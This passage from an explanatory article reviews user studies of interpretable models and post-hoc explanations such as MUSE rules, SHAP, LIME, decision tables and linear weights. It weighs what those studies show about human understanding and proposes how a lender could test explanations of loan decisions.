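The formats differed in accuracy by only a few answers. If the 33 people were split evenly, each format received 55 answers, and the gap between the nested rules and the flat set was about three of them. A study would need roughly 410 independent answers per format to detect a gap of that size four times out of five. The differences in time are larger, but Lakkaraju and colleagues give only averages, so a few slow readers could account for part of them. Lakkaraju and Caruana had already published the same figures for BETA in 2017, so the second paper doesn't replicate the first.

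The questions also suited the nested format. Each was about one part of the data, so a reader could go straight to the matching region, while a reader of the decision list had to work through the earlier rules. A question about the whole model, such as which features ever matter, would require reading every region. MUSE also tends to produce shorter rules than the other two learners, so the effects of nesting and shorter rules can't be separated in this study. In the second study, the researchers chose the right regions for the participants, but a doctor would have to know which features to ask for.

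The third study compared MUSE with LIME. Lakkaraju and colleagues had planned to use the same questions, but a few people who tried them found them almost impossible to answer with LIME, which doesn't specify where each of its local models applies. The researchers instead showed 12 people both explanations and asked which they would rather use for such questions. All 12 chose MUSE, but LIME wasn't designed for this task, and the study didn't measure how well they understood either explanation.

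### Mixture of experts against SHAP

Ismail and colleagues compared a gated model with a black-box neural network explained post hoc with SHAP. Both predicted daily sales at Rossmann stores. Like a two-level rule model, the gated model was divided into a selector and small readable parts, but these were a linear gate and 20 linear experts instead of rules.

Participants saw one day's data for a store and two tables, one with the weights of the expert the gate had chosen and one with the SHAP scores. They could also look through the training data. They then had to say whether each model's prediction would rise, fall or stay the same after a change, such as an increase in customers from 712 to 800. Fifteen people gave 77 responses. They were right 69% of the time with the expert's weights and 42% with SHAP, where guessing would give 33%. They said they trusted the expert's weights more in 87%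 of cases and SHAP more in 6.5%.

The instructions probably explain much of this gap. Participants were told that a positive number means sales rise as the feature increases, and a negative number means they fall. This is true of a linear expert's weights, provided the change doesn't make the gate choose another expert, but it isn't true of SHAP scores. Suppose a network predicts $10 of sales per customer and the average store has 800 customers. A store with 700 customers gets a SHAP score of −$1,000, although each extra customer still raises the prediction. Anyone who followed the instructions would answer that sales fall as customers increase. In Ismail and colleagues' example, the expert's weight for customers is +1.18 and the SHAP score is −0.82.

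The study shows that people can easily misread SHAP scores as directions of change, and users without a researcher's instructions may make the same mistake. It gives little evidence of how well people understand the gated model as a whole, because participants saw one expert and not the gate or the other 19. Ismail and colleagues acknowledge that the whole mixture may be harder to interpret than a single readable model. Both models predicted every example correctly, so the answers about trust don't show whether people would notice a wrong prediction.

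*Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023) tested explanations of a model that classified apartments by price. Users understood SHAP's plots less well when the prediction was near the boundary between two classes. A loan officer who reviews borderline applications would mostly see cases like that.

### Tables, trees, rules and weights

Other experiments compare readable forms with one another. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans and colleagues, 2011) tested how well people solved problems with decision tables, binary trees, ordinary if-then rules and oblique rules, whose conditions combine several features as the loan gate does. People answered significantly more accurately, quickly and confidently with decision tables, which they also voted the easiest to use.

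A decision table, such as the grid that sorts all loan applicants into 12 kinds, lists the outcome for every combination of conditions. On this evidence, a lender might do better to give its officers the grid than the nested rules. But a decision table soon becomes too large, since ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations. Nested rules could then be the better choice, though the MUSE studies did not compare them with decision tables.

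A much larger experiment found that neither rules nor weights were better overall. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) trained neural networks to classify wines as good or bad and mushrooms as edible or poisonous, using six features for each. They explained each network with a global surrogate, either a small decision tree or a linear model with a weight for each feature. Some of the 340 participants saw only one kind of explanation, and others saw both. Everyone first predicted the network's label for 40 cases, with the explanation visible for only some of them. They then tried to reverse the network's label in 40 cases by changing one feature.

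On the mushroom data, people predicted 78.7% of labels correctly when they could see the tree and 65.6% when they could see the weights. Bin Rawshan and colleagues note that this dataset has more non-linear patterns, which suit a tree. When the researchers hid the tree, accuracy fell to 63.9% on both datasets, so people could read the rules but didn't remember them well. Hiding the weights made no significant difference. On the wine data, people who had learned from the weights scored 72.3% with the explanation hidden, more than eight points higher than those who had learned from the tree.

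Reversing the label was harder. On the wine data, people succeeded 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with rules, while the mushroom data showed no significant difference. The researchers excluded another 300 people who failed a short comprehension test, so these results describe only people who could read the format. For a lender, the experiment suggests choosing the format that fits the pattern in its data and keeping the rules on screen.

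### Does seeing inside a model improve decisions?

The strongest test of transparency alone keeps the predictions fixed and changes only what people see. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues did this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), which reports four experiments with 3,800 people who estimated New York apartment prices with help from a linear model. The model used either two or eight features, and only some people were shown its weights as well as its predictions.

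As expected, people who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they didn't follow its predictions more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. Following them more closely would have helped on ordinary apartments, where the model alone was more accurate than the people who adjusted its estimates.

Transparency also made one kind of mistake harder to correct. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overvalued an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who saw the weights stayed closer to this estimate than people who didn't. The result held in a second experiment with prices scaled down to typical American levels.

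Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights distracted people from the odd layout. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those with the transparent model then corrected its errors better than their counterparts in the first two experiments. In the fourth, a note drew attention to unusual apartments, and the disadvantage of transparency almost disappeared. A lender could likewise ask officers for their opinion before showing them the rules, and flag unusual applications. The findings also support limiting a model's size, because in the first two experiments people who saw all eight weights were worse at guessing the model's predictions than every other group, including people who saw no weights.

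These experiments had no post-hoc explanations. In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) compared interpretable models with black boxes on public-policy problems and didn't find the interpretable ones more explainable. They suggest that more information about a model can confuse people, which agrees with the results for eight weights.

### Understanding an explanation is not understanding the black box

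In the MUSE studies, an answer was correct if it followed from the printed rules. The network could still have labeled the patient differently, because the rules matched its labels in only about 80% of cases. Even a participant who read the rules perfectly could not have been "absolutely sure" of the network's label for the 65-year-old woman.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a person applies an explanation correctly in a share $u$ of cases, and the explanation has fidelity $f$. If there are two labels and the two kinds of error are independent, the person predicts the black box correctly in a share

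$$uf + (1-u)(1-f)$$

of cases. The second term counts the cases where a reading mistake happens to cancel out a mistake in the explanation. With $u = 0.945$ and $f = 0.80$, the result is 77%. If the rules were the model, $f$ would be 1 and the person would be right 94.5% of the time.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues did score people against the network, and they chose cases in which each surrogate matched the network 90% of the time. By the same formula, the 78.7% score for mushrooms means that people applied the tree correctly in about 86% of cases, which is probably what they would have scored if the tree had been making the decisions.

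Low fidelity is even more harmful when people want to change a decision. Participants with rules tended to make smaller changes, probably because they remembered the exact thresholds, but the network's boundary often differed from those thresholds. In computer simulations by Bin Rawshan and colleagues, simulated users who moved further past the threshold succeeded more often. Chloe runs the same risk if she pays her debt down to a limit that only the surrogate uses.

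Some errors in an explanation may do little harm, though. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 200 people and a simulated classifier that followed a rule the researchers had written. The classifier sorted graphs of a quantity over time into two classes according to small peaks or troughs. The researchers highlighted the part of each graph that had supposedly determined its class, and varied how much of the highlighted area was correct. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the class in 20 more rounds.

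| Correct share of the highlighting | Labels predicted correctly | People who could state the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% than at 100%, but the drop at 85% could have been due to chance. Even with perfect highlighting, only 23 of 51 participants predicted at least 80% of labels correctly, and 11 of those 23 couldn't state the rule. Like an attribution, highlighting shows where to look but doesn't give the rule.

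People were also poor judges of their own understanding. At 70% correctness, 40% of participants agreed that they understood how the classifier worked, although their predictions were barely better than guesses. A lender therefore can't test an explanation by asking applicants if they understood it.

### When professionals make the decisions

Most of these participants were students or online workers with nothing at stake. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) tested explanations in a setting closer to real work. Their 37 participants, who included professional fraud analysts, reviewed cases from a company's fraud-detection system and from public datasets on risks such as credit default. They saw the model's score either alone or with one of eight versions of Shapley values, shown as a bar chart with written reasons. Across 3,735 reviews, no version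 made the decisions more accurate, but explanations consistently made the reviewers more confident. This added confidence may make analysts less likely to question a wrong score.

Standard measures of explanation quality, such as faithfulness and sparsity (how few features carry most of the score), also did not predict which explanations people found clear or useful. A method that scores well on such measures may therefore not help the people who use it. The study doesn't show that rules would have worked better, because none of the reviewers had rules to use.

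Explanations can improve decisions in some tasks. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) defines the behavioural value of an explanation as the difference in average accuracy between people who have it and people who don't. A reanalysis of two earlier experiments found that in one, all three explanations reliably helped people detect deceptive texts. In the other, where people judged whether texts were positive or negative, the explanations added little to what people could already work out from the text and the model's prediction. An explanation can improve a decision only if it tells the person something new that bears on the outcome. A fraud analyst who already has the transaction record and the model's score may learn nothing new from a list of the features that raised the score.

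### What a decisive study would measure

A lender could test which approach its own officers understand better by randomly assigning them to groups that review the same past applicants. One group would use a two-level rule model that makes its own predictions. The others would use the ensemble with SHAP, the ensemble with a two-level surrogate, the ensemble with no explanation, or no model at all. Adding a group that uses a flat rule set or a decision table of similar accuracy would show whether nesting helps.

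The loan officers would predict what their model will decide for new applicants and suggest changes that would reverse a refusal. The researchers would check both by running the model, because checking against the surrogate would hide the surrogate's errors. The officers would then make their own decisions, which the researchers would compare with which applicants repaid. Some applications should contain an obvious fault that misleads the model, such as a debt entered with an extra zero, to test whether officers notice it.

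The rule model and the ensemble will sometimes disagree, so the choice of applicants matters. If both models make the same prediction for every applicant in the test, any difference between the groups comes from what the officers see. With a random sample of applicants, the difference would also reflect any gap in accuracy between the models, and the lender needs that result to choose a system. The lender should also compare each group with its model working alone, since the officers' changes may make the decisions worse, as people's changes did for apartment prices.

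Explanations for applicants need a separate test because applicants see only one decision and want to know how to change it. Researchers could give Chloe's record to several hundred people, half with the rule that would approve her and half with her SHAP scores, and ask each person what she should do next. They could then run the model on every suggestion to count how many would get her the loan.
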